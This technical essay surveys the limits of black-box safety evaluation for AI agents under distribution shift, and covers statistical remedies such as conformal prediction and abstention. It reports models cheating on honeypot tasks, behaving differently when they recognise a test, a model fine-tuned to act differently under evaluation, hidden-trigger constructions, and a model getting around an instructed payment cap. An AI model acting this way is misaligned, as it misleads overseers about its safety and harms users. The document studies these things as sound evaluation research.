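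The largest errors came mostly from the environment. If the replay had matched the real system perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was a difference in how it generated the responses, which it has since corrected.

For a chatbot whose users change slowly, this is encouraging evidence that the shift in conversations from one model to the next is small enough to manage. We can infer little from it about larger shifts. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", which would include giving a chatbot a mailbox and a payment tool.

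An experiment with older conversations gives some idea of what a larger shift does. Replaying new models on WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than in the rest. The old data covered these categories least, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample consisted of conversations with at most two user messages, which offer few occasions for an agent's failures.

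### Recognising a test and acting differently

A model may recognise every test and still behave the same way in tests as in real use. When the total variation distance (TV) between tests and real use is at least 0.946, adding it to the harm rate in tests gives an upper limit of at least 94.6% on the harm rate in real use. That limit is too loose to help, so researchers have to measure the difference in behaviour between tests and real use separately.

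*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares decisions that six models at OpenAI made in tests with comparable decisions in production. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made the agents look less safe than they were. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

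In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated produced no significant change. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often misstated the test's purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and production. The experiment supports the claim that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its behaviour. The evidence that these beliefs explain the gap with production is weaker, because it is a correlation across six models.

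Their null result may mean that awareness of a test had little effect on these agents. But the agents may already have recognised the tests, as GPT-5.2 did almost every time when asked, and so learned nothing new from the extra sentence. An operator therefore can't conclude from this result that an agent would behave the same way in a test it mistook for real use.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures for earlier models as 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% are those that scored 6 or higher,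 which requires a link between the internal readings and a concrete choice. Mythos Preview's 29% is not comparable with the 43% because it includes transcripts in which the model merely considered the possibility of a test.

As cheema points out, the card does not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Even if the audit had found no serious harm, the harm rate in the same scenarios without awareness could be anywhere from 0 to 43%, assuming the scores are right and awareness made no difference in the other 57% of transcripts. This range applies only to the audit's scenarios, which are not a sample of real use.

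*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot task with a chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

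This contrasts with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a similar statement had no significant effect. The experiment used one environment and a line chosen because it seemed most likely to be revealing, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. In a separate coding task with flawed scoring, Fable 5.2 still cheated. But the result shows that, for at least one current model, announcing a test can make cheating look about five times rarer. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would cheat if it were sure the task was real. That rate could be higher than 34%, because the model may have suspected a test in those runs too.

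## Why calibration data alone cannot restore the guarantee

Importance weighting, conformal prediction and off-policy evaluation each fail in a different way when the calibration and deployment distributions don't overlap, and no other method can get a guarantee from the same data. The calibration data would look the same whether the system is safe or dangerous in deployment. An operator who wants a guarantee has to add something, such as new labels or an assumption.

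### Two agents with the same test results

Suppose agents A and B respond identically in every chat without tools. With tools, A never does harm and B does harm in every session. An operator is about to deploy one of them and doesn't know which. The argument that the calibration data can't settle the question has four premises:

1. None of the calibration conversations involved tools, and every deployment session will.
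2. The operator has no labels from deployment.
3. The operator sees what the agent does but can't inspect its internals.
4. The operator may not assume anything about how behaviour in chats carries over to sessions with tools.

A and B respond identically in chats, so any given set of calibration results is equally probable for both, and a method that uses only those results must give both the same estimate. An estimated harm rate of 20% would be 20 percentage points too high for A and 80 too low for B. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least 100 points, so one of them is at least 50. Collecting three million chats instead of 3,000 would not change this.

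Confidence limits have the same problem. B's harm rate is 100%, so a valid 95% procedure must return an upper limit of 100% at least 95% of the time. The procedure can't distinguish A from B, so it must return 100% just as often for A. Any valid guarantee is therefore almost always vacuous, even for an agent that never does harm.

The results fit A exactly as well as B, so none of this shows that the agent is dangerous. An operator who deployed A and estimated a harm rate of 0% would be right, but the 3,000 chats wouldn't justify that estimate.

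*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this argument for behavioural tests of language models, and presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and the model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that ordinary training can deliberately produce a model that behaves this way, but not that this happens by accident.

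### A bound for random tests

Full separation is the extreme case. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, covers cases where the dangerous inputs are merely rare in testing. The proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers. For at least one of the two systems, any estimate of the deployment risk has an average absolute error of at least

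(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

- m is the number of tests, which the evaluator draws at random from the calibration distribution.
- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that a deployment input is a trigger.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. If loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, L is the difference in harm rates.

Triggers do not have to involve deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

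The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that none of the m tests contains a trigger, in which case the two systems look the same. Their deployment risks differ by δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between those risks is off by at least δL/2. Without a trigger in the data, the estimate is on the wrong side for one of the two systems, so the average error across the two is at least δL/4.

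This calculation leaves out errors on the correct side of the midpoint. Counting them doubles the bound. With ε = 0 and δ = L = 1, the doubled bound matches the 50 points for agents A and B. The table shows both versions for δ = L = 1.

| Trigger probability in tests (ε) | Tests (m) | Chance of no trigger | Srivastava's bound | Doubled bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
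| One in a million | 3,000 | 99.7% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One in a million | 100,000 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 37% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 5% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A little overlap therefore helps only when there are millions of tests. Even then, a low bound means only that this argument no longer rules out an accurate estimate.

### Evaluators who choose their own inputs

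An evaluator who could choose the tests would simply drive the car in snow. For evaluators of this kind, who can also adapt each test to earlier results, Srivastava's bound is only

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

If ε is one in a million, L is 1 and there are 100,000 tests, this is about 0.0000002, one millionth of the bound for random tests.

The bound is so weak because the triggers must be hard to find with any search method. Srivastava places them at random over all inputs, so any input the evaluator tries is a trigger with probability ε. But a deployment input is then also a trigger with probability ε on average, so the unsafe system is hardly more dangerous than the safe one.

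A strong bound needs triggers that are common in deployment but that the evaluator can't produce. Srivastava constructs them with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can make every deployment input a trigger. An evaluator who has neither the key nor a way to compute the function has a negligible chance of finding a trigger in any feasible number of tests. An evaluator who could compute the function wouldn't need the key, because they could choose any second part and calculate the matching first part. Nobody has proved that trapdoor one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography relies on them.

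Evaluators can test ordinary shifts directly, unlike this hidden kind. They can write medical questions or give the agent a payment tool, then have staff check what it does. These checks provide new labels, which are useful to the extent that the tests resemble real use.

### Adding unlabelled deployment data

Srivastava's evaluator has no deployment inputs, but unlabelled ones wouldn't help it distinguish A from B, since users could send both agents the same requests. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for correcting the probabilities of a judge model. In their proof, every question in the new domain looks the same and gets the same score from the judge. The answers are correct 25% of the time in one possible world and 75% in another. Whatever probability the correction method returns, it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

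Earlier impossibility results come from domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labels in one population and has to work in another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: the two sets of inputs are similar, some classifier of the chosen type does well on both, and the shift is purely a covariate shift. It proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two does not guarantee success.

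*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates one of these failures with points on a line. The old inputs lie at odd multiples of a small step and all have the label 0. The new inputs lie at even multiples and all have the label 1. A domain classifier that can only pick out an interval of the line would barely distinguish the two sets, but a simple cut-off rule that is perfect on the old inputs is wrong on nearly all the new ones. Covariate shift holds here only because no input occurs in both sets, so no input's label could have changed. The same is true of any shift with full separation, so assuming covariate shift gives the agent's operator no information about the new labels.

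Unlabelled data can be a poor substitute for labels even when overlap is good. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), studied a problem in which no density ratio exceeds 2 and the learner knows that all new inputs share one label, either 0 or 1. Labelling one new input would reveal which it is. Without that label, the learner needs an input that appears in both the labelled and the unlabelled sample. By their formula, with a trillion possible inputs, the learner needs at least 775,000 examples in total for a 90% chance of reaching 90% accuracy.

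Without labels for the new data, measuring an existing system's accuracy on it is no easier than training a new system. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption allows just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. Otherwise, different assumptions can fit the same data and give different accuracies.

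Suppose the chatbot's monitor flags 10% of test conversations, and a fifth of the flagged conversations and none of the others are harmful. In deployment it flags 20%. Under covariate shift, a fifth of the flagged conversations are still harmful, so the harm rate has risen from 2% to 4%. But the cause could be a label shift, in which harmful conversations become more common while harmful and harmless ones each look the same as before. The harm rate is then 12.9%. We can't tell from the flags alone which shift occurred.

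### Whether real systems are worst cases

Agent B exists only for the argument, and an operator could object that real systems don't behave like Agent B. Srivastava agrees that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

There is also evidence that test results often carry over to new data. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. They predict the accuracy on new data from the share of unlabelled new examples above the same threshold. On many image and text benchmarks, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They add that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts.

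However, systems can match on test results and behave differently elsewhere without anyone designing them to. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared models whose training differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In fields from medical imaging to language processing, the models did equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests. A gap in accuracy on a stress test is still far less extreme than the contrast between A and B.

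In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found. This is one company's experience, so it doesn't show how often audits miss such problems.

To support a guarantee, the operator would need to know what share of systems that pass a chat test do harm with tools. If one in 100 were like B and the rest like A, the expected harm rate would be 1%, ten times the operator's limit. To estimate that share, the operator would need labelled tool-use sessions from many comparable systems and a reason to think the new agent is typical of them.

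### Whether behaviour is smooth or unchanging

The operator might instead assume that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. If the probability of harm changes by at most some amount per unit of distance between inputs, the operator can use labels from chats to bound the probability of harm in nearby sessions. The operator then has to justify both the measure of distance and the maximum rate of change. Data from chats can't establish that rate for sessions with tools, because A and B behave identically in chats. The bank-transfer experiment suggests that the rate can be high, since adding a tool to the same prompts made a model break its rules.

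Smoothness may also be too weak an assumption when there are many features. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* restates another lower bound, proved by Ben-David and Urner, for inputs whose features each run from 0 to 1. Even if inputs with different labels are always at least half a unit apart, a learner without new labels can need about 6 × 10²³ examples to meet the same 90% targets with 100 features. This is a worst case, but it applies even when overlap is good, and the agent's operator doesn't have good overlap.

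A stronger assumption is that some representation of the input determines the outcome in the same way before and after the shift. Domain-adversarial training is a way to search for such a representation. It trains a network to do its task using features that don't reveal which population an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that making the two populations look alike can't provide labels where the old data have none.

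The usual error bounds in domain adaptation contain the same assumption. They limit the error on the new population to the sum of the error on the old population, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. That last term usually can't be estimated without some labels from the new population. Assuming it is small means assuming that one rule works for both populations.

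The operator could also try to make testing and deployment indistinguishable, since a system that can't tell them apart can't behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro measures how well the system can tell them apart by the mutual information I, in natural units, between what it observes and whether it is in a test. If both settings are equally likely, the total variation distance between the system's behaviour in them is at most √(2I). Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.001 by this formula requires an I of at most 0.0000005. If an agent's list of tools always reveals whether it is in a test, I is 0.69 and the formula sets no limit, because √(2I) exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. Even for a subtler difference, the operator would have to prove that almost no information leaks, which samples can't do without further assumptions.

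### Whether inspecting the internals would help

A and B give the same outputs in chats but may differ internally. The two-agent argument assumes the operator sees only outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to an operator who can examine the weights and activations. That operator still has to show that the internal difference is detectable and predicts harm. Santos-Grueiro calls it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robustly good behaviour rather than a habit specific to tests.

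Srivastava calculates how much data an internal probe would need to estimate deployment risk. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the dangerous state is present and when it is absent, the formula requires about 62,000 test examples and 62,000 deployment examples to estimate the risk within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The deployment examples need no labels, because the probe is used only to count how often the dangerous state occurs.

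The method requires knowing the probe's accuracy and the average harm in the dangerous state. With full separation, the calibration data may contain no examples of that state, in which case the operator cannot measure either quantity from the data. The operator could induce the state artificially to get examples, but would then have to show that the artificial state matches the one in deployment.

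### Whether the operator can gather labels

One labelled session with tools would be enough to tell A from B, but real agents can have any harm rate in between. Under the rule of three, the operator needs about 3,000 harmless sessions to support a limit of 0.1%. Those sessions have to be a random sample of deployment, and the reviewers have to recognise the harms that tools make possible. Sessions that staff stage before release may not qualify, partly because many models can recognise a test. Labels from real use avoid that problem, but users bear the harm while the operator collects them. At a harm rate of 1%, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 harmful sessions.

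With enough new labels, also training on the old ones can make a classifier less accurate. The survey describes a bound on the error of a classifier trained on a mixture of both. Beyond a certain number of new labels, the bound is lowest when the old data get no weight. That number is smaller when the two populations differ more.

The number of labels needed also depends on what they are used for. Afrin and Shihab designed a test that uses labels from both domains to prove that an old correction no longer works. In simulations based on their judges' records, the test detected only 13% of the bad corrections with 1,024 labels from each domain, and none with 128.

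## What can take the place of overlap

An operator whose calibration data do not cover deployment has five main ways to support a safety claim. The table lists what each adds to the data and the result each gives under full separation.

| Substitute | What the operator adds | Result under full separation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | The share of deployment that the old data cover | A limit of 100% |
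| Smoothness | A limit on how fast outcomes change between inputs | A limit that rests entirely on the assumed rate |
| Abstention | A rule for refusing unfamiliar inputs | The system refuses everything, unless further assumptions settle the answers |
| Restriction | A cap on how far behaviour may move from what staff tested | The old system |
| Deployment labels | Checked outcomes from real use | A guarantee that takes effect only after some failures |

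### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the calibration data cover 80% of deployment sessions, and the harm rate among those is at most 0.1%. Even if all the remaining sessions are harmful, the overall rate is at most 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 20.1%. This bound assumes only that outcomes in the uncovered sessions lie in a known range, here from 0 to 1. It can't be tightened without more information, because the data don't rule out harm in every uncovered session. If the data cover no sessions, the bound is 100%. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and Khan and colleagues start from them in their work on off-policy evaluation without overlap.

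The operator can estimate the uncovered share without labels. If none of 3,000 random deployment sessions is uncovered, the uncovered share is at most 0.1% by the rule of three, and the overall harm limit is then about 0.2%. Each of the two limits behind that total has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the operator can claim only 90% confidence in it. The operator also needs a rule for recognising uncovered sessions. They are easy to recognise when they come with a list of tools, but hard when they differ from old sessions only by an unusual phrase.

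A worst-case bound is more useful when the worst outcome is tolerable. Suppose the agent can cause harm only by losing money, and the payment software refuses to send more than $50 per session. The average loss is then at most $50 per session, even under full separation. The software has to enforce this cap, because in the bank-transfer experiment a model got around a cap that was only stated in its instructions.

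### Assuming that outcomes change smoothly

Khan, Saveski and Ugander narrow the worst-case range with the smoothness assumption from the previous section, that the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For an uncovered session x and any covered session x′, the chance of harm then satisfies

h(x) ≤ h(x′) + L × (distance from x to x′).

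The operator uses whichever covered session gives the lowest limit. The operator can ignore other uncovered sessions, because a limit that goes through one of them is never lower than the direct limit.

Suppose the chance of harm is at most 0.1% in every covered session, and each uncovered session is 0.1 units from a covered one. With L = 1, the chance of harm in an uncovered session is at most 10.1%, so the overall limit falls from 20.1% to 2.1%. With L = 0.05, the overall limit falls to 0.2%. The formula also works under full separation. If every session were 0.1 units from a labelled chat, L = 0.05 would give a limit of 0.6%, though that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed value of L.

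Khan and colleagues tested the method on records of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. They simulated an old policy that showed only promising articles to users who scored below 0.5 on a feature associated with clicking. The new policies lowered this cutoff, so some users could see articles that the old policy never showed them. With a cutoff of 0.4, 4.3% of visits were uncovered, and assuming L = 1 made the range for the click rate 91.5% narrower than the worst-case range. With a cutoff of 0.25, 16.8% of visits were uncovered, and the range was 73.5% narrower. An outcome model used alone overestimated the new policies' click rates.

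They also tested what happens when L is too small, using 1,299 records from a yeast dataset. Each record has eight features and one of four labels, and a policy succeeds when it picks the right label. The old policy was the same as the new one, except that it never picked a label to which the new policy gave a probability below 5%. The table shows how often the fitted outcome model satisfied the assumed L where there was overlap, and how often the range contained the true success rate to within one percentage point.

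| Assumed L | Model obeys L, 1,000 examples | Range is right, 1,000 examples | Model obeys L, 10,000 examples | Range is right, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 59.7% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 64.6% | 100% | 96.9% |
| No limit (worst case) | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 99.2% |

L = 2 looked consistent with the data in every trial with 1,000 examples, but the data contradicted it in most trials with 10,000. Labelled data can therefore show that an assumed L is too small, but not that it is large enough for inputs the data don't cover. The steepest slope between covered inputs is only a lower limit on L, because outcomes may change faster where there are no labelled data, as with agents A and B.

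For this reason, the researchers suggest working backwards from the decision rather than choosing one value of L in advance. In the Yahoo example, an operator who wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% with a cutoff of 0.3 could be sure of it only if L was at most 0.5. The operator can then ask whether past data and knowledge of the subject make that limit plausible.

Inputs with many features are usually far apart, which makes the bounds loose. Estimation also needs more examples as the number of features grows. The rate that Khan and colleagues prove implies that, with eight features, halving the typical error takes about 1,000 times as many examples, and no method can do much better in the worst case. They leave confidence intervals for the smoothness bounds to future work, so the operator would have no standard way to account for sampling error.

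Sometimes it is more natural to assume which way the risk changes than how fast it changes. If harm never becomes less likely as an agent's spending limit rises, labelled sessions with a $1,000 limit give an upper bound on the harm rate in otherwise similar sessions with a $100 limit, even though the two sets do not overlap. This assumption can also be wrong, because an agent with a lower limit might split payments more often.

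### Conformal prediction with transport distances

Density ratios depend on how often the same input occurs in both datasets and ignore how close different inputs are. Suppose a thermometer reports whole degrees, and its replacement reports them a tenth of a degree too high. No new reading equals an old one, so total variation distance (TV) is 1 and the density ratio does not exist, even though every reading has moved by only 0.1 degrees. Transport distances measure this kind of movement by matching examples across the two distributions and calculating how far apart the matched examples are.

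Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift with two numbers. Every example may move by up to ε, and in addition a share ρ of the examples may move anywhere. With ε = 0, this is the same as a limit on TV. If the scores used in conformal prediction shift in this way, the threshold that guarantees a target coverage of β is

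(the β + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε,

before any allowance for having a finite sample.

Suppose that 80% of a large set of calibration scores are at most 0.60 and 90% are at most 0.85. Without a shift, a threshold of 0.60 gives 80% coverage. If scores can rise by 0.05 and 10% of the examples can change completely, the threshold must be 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90. If 20% or more can change completely, the only safe choice is to include every answer. The earlier method without density ratios, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, had the same limitation. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee for this kind of shift holds on average over calibration samples, so coverage can be lower for a particular sample.

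The operator has to choose ε and ρ, and unlabelled data are not enough to justify the choice because the scores depend on the true labels as well as the inputs. Aolaritei and colleagues use a Lipschitz condition on the scoring rule to translate a shift in inputs and labels into a shift in scores. The operator can examine the scoring rule, but still has to assume how far the labels have shifted.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows how to use unlabelled deployment inputs to bound the coverage lost to a shift. For each input, the method calculates the score that every possible label would receive. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest of these, which gives an upper bound on the coverage loss, averaged over all target levels. The method then weights the calibration examples to make this bound as small as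 possible.

The method was tested on photographs that others had deliberately corrupted, for instance with noise or fog. There were 1,000 possible labels, and the target coverage was 90%. These results are for the most severe corruption.

| Method | Coverage | Average number of labels in a set |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.8% | 3 |
| Estimated density ratios | 48.2% | 29 |
| Transport, using the lowest and highest scores | 74.7% | 151 |
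| Transport, using guessed scores | 84.0% | 266 |
| Best possible, with labels from deployment | 89.7% | 339 |

The version with guessed scores uses labels drawn from the model's probabilities and labels drawn at random. The true scores usually fell between the scores from these two kinds of labels, but this is not guaranteed. Both transport methods did much better than estimated density ratios but still missed the target. Another method, based on the model's uncertainty, reached 86.1% coverage on the same images but only 31.2% when the label frequencies also changed, while the version with guessed scores stayed at about 84%.

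The range of possible scores is often wide. If the chatbot's monitor gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95 and "harmful" a probability of 0.01, the true label's score is 0.05 if "harmless" is correct and 0.99 if "harmful" is correct. The method also only reweights old scores, so its threshold cannot exceed the highest of them. If the true labels in agent sessions all scored higher than that, coverage would be zero whatever the weights. Correia and Louizos caution that weighting can reduce accuracy when there is little or no shift.

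*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines a transport distance with importance weighting. Across six datasets, the method reduced the gap between actual and target coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The importance weighting still needs overlap.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

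A system can also decline to answer when its calibration data give no support. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for this approach that holds for any deployment distribution, including inputs chosen by an attacker. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with it on the old inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones.
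3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier remains.

This works because the true labelling rule is assumed to be one of the classifiers in the search. If the trained classifier were wrong on many of the new inputs it still accepts, the search would find the true rule and refuse those inputs. The guarantee covers errors on new inputs and refusals of old ones. For the share of new inputs that the system refuses, the researchers show only that

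refusals in deployment ≤ refusals in calibration + TV.

Under full separation, the total variation distance (TV) is 1, so the system may refuse everything. It has to do so in the case of agents A and B, because two rules agree on every chat but disagree on every session with tools. If the search included only rules that ignore the list of tools, Rejectron might accept those sessions, but the error guarantee would then depend on the true rule also ignoring the tools.

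The guarantee requires many examples. It applies to classifiers of limited flexibility, as measured by the VC dimension. A linear rule with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. For such a rule, 3,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled examples guarantee only that the error rate is at most 99%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion examples of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples must grow with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many. Their algorithm assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so the guarantee does not cover conditional shift.

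Theorists have also studied testable learning with distribution shift, in which an algorithm tests the new inputs as a group and either returns a classifier with a limit on its error for those inputs or declines. The algorithm must return a classifier when the training and new inputs come from the same distribution, but it may always decline when their distributions don't overlap at all.

Most systems use a simpler rule and refuse when the model's confidence is low. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs and its confidence ranks them perfectly, it can answer those 90% without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that this benefit depends on the ranking. Rescaling the confidence scores barely helps because it rarely changes their order, and a distribution shift adds further error. A monitor that gives "harmless" a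 probability of 0.95 in every agent session would refuse none. An attacker who finds one input on which the classifier is confidently wrong can keep sending it, and a rule fixed before deployment will accept it every time. Rejectron therefore looks at the new inputs before deciding what to refuse.

For agents, the decision to accept or refuse has to take account of the whole session, because an acceptable final answer can follow a harmful tool call. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores S₁, S₂, … into

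1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)….

Ten steps with a score of 0.05 each give a combined score of 0.40. The operator accepts a session if its score is below a threshold, and otherwise intervenes, for example by sending it to a person. The threshold is the highest one for which

(1 + number of failed calibration sessions it would accept) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If old and new sessions are exchangeable, the share of future sessions that the system accepts and that fail is then at most α on average. For α = 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 labelled agent sessions, even if none failed, and can't use labelled chats instead.

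Opoku and Banahene handle gradual change by giving more weight to calibration sessions that resemble the current one, and they treat a small effective sample size as a warning. If all the calibration sessions are equally unlike the current one, the weights are equal, so the warning never appears.

### Keeping behaviour close to what staff tested

Instead of refusing inputs, an operator can limit how differently the new system acts. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with an old policy that the operator considers safe and a new one that should perform better. They cap how much likelier any action can become. For an action a in situation x, the restricted policy is proportional to

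min(new(a|x), β × old(a|x)).

The restricted policy moves from the old policy to the new one as β increases. To choose β, the operator starts with a very small value and raises it. At each step, the operator estimates the restricted policy's harm rate by reweighting the old policy's labelled actions. The operator also gives the next, unseen action a share of the weight and counts it as harmful. The operator stops just before the estimate exceeds the tolerated rate α.

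The guarantee is that the harm rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × s,

where s is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration example replaces another. For α = 0.1%, a value of s of only 1% raises the limit to about 1.1%. The guarantee also assumes exact weights, which in practice have to be estimated, and it averages over situations and calibration samples.

A strict tolerance permits only a small shift. Suppose the operator has 3,000 labelled responses with no harm, and their weights average 1. With a tolerance of α = 0.1%, an unseen response can have a weight of at most about 3, so no response can be more than about three times as likely as before. For a response of 2,000 tokens, an average increase of 0.055% in each token's probability would reach that limit.

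The experiments used much looser limits. On three datasets, the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the target of 20%, and the restricted policy sometimes learned more accurately than the unrestricted one. In a simulation of biological molecule design, over 80% of the unrestricted policy's proposals eventually broke the constraints. Moderate control, with α above 60%, improved the results because the policy wasted fewer trials on unusable designs. These tests support the method where failures are common and do little harm, which is a very different setting from one with a harm limit of 0.1%.

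Prinster and colleagues require the old and new policies to have the same set of possible actions, and they suggest meeting this requirement by mixing a little of the old policy into the new one. If the new policy otherwise takes only actions that the old one never took, the cap removes all of them, and rescaling what remains gives the old policy. The system is then as safe as before but gains nothing from the update.

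The method also assumes that the situations do not change. A new list of tools is part of the situation, so the operator can't use labelled chats to choose β for the agent. The operator would first need a policy known to be safe when tools are available. One candidate is software that blocks every tool call, although the model might still write different text after reading the list. A more useful starting point might allow the agent to draft payments but require a person to approve each one before any money moves, which would make the agent slower.

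### Learning from deployment labels

Labels from real use remove the need for overlap because they come from the distribution that the guarantee must cover. Replaying real conversations also produces relevant labels, but only for conversations that people have already had. A harm limit needs far more labels than the 16 that helped to correct judge models.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It adjusts the tolerated error rate after each labelled case:

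αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used for case t, and γ is the size of the adjustment. The value of errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises αₜ slightly.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the cases arise. Adding up the adjustments over T cases gives

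number of misses = αT + (α₁ − αₜ at the end)/γ.

Once αₜ falls below zero, the prediction set contains every label and cannot miss, so αₜ never falls below −γ. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, misses can exceed the target number by at most 21. Over 1,000 cases, that means at most 121 misses, or 12.1%. Over a million cases, 21 extra misses have a negligible effect on the miss rate.

The limit does not determine when the misses occur. With the same settings, the first 23 prediction sets could all be wrong before αₜ falls below zero. The method can also reach its long-run coverage with useless predictions. Suppose that every set is wrong unless it contains all the labels. The method will then settle into about nine complete sets for every wrong one, which gives 90% coverage.

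Sequential risk monitoring is designed to raise an alarm when the harm rate is too high. The operator can keep a running score that starts at 1. To test whether the harm rate exceeds 0.1%, with 1% as the alternative, the operator multiplies the score by 10 after each labelled session that was harmful and by about 0.991 after each that was harmless. These factors are the ratios of each outcome's probability at the two rates. If the true rate never exceeds 0.1%, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. The operator can therefore check after every session without adding to the risk of a false alarm.

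One harmful session can never trigger this alarm, because it multiplies the score by only 10. If the true harm rate is 1%, the alarm takes 210 to 380 labelled sessions on average, two to four of them harmful. If staff label only one session in 100, an average of 210 to 380 users suffer harm before the alarm. Delays in labelling add to the total. If the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and banks take 30 days to confirm a fraudulent payment, then at a harm rate of 1%, about 3,000 harmful sessions occur before the first label arrives.

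Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop an agent before it gives its final answer. This could prevent a first failure if the risk scores rise before the harmful step. The operator can't learn from chats whether the scores will rise in time, because no such step was possible in them.

### Harms too rare or too severe to learn from

A retailer that sends the wrong item can apologise, refund the customer and adjust the system. When failures are common and cheap to fix, an adaptive method's early errors may be acceptable in exchange for accuracy later. If an agent could empty a customer's savings account or cause a death, the operator can't accept the first such failure as a way to improve the system.

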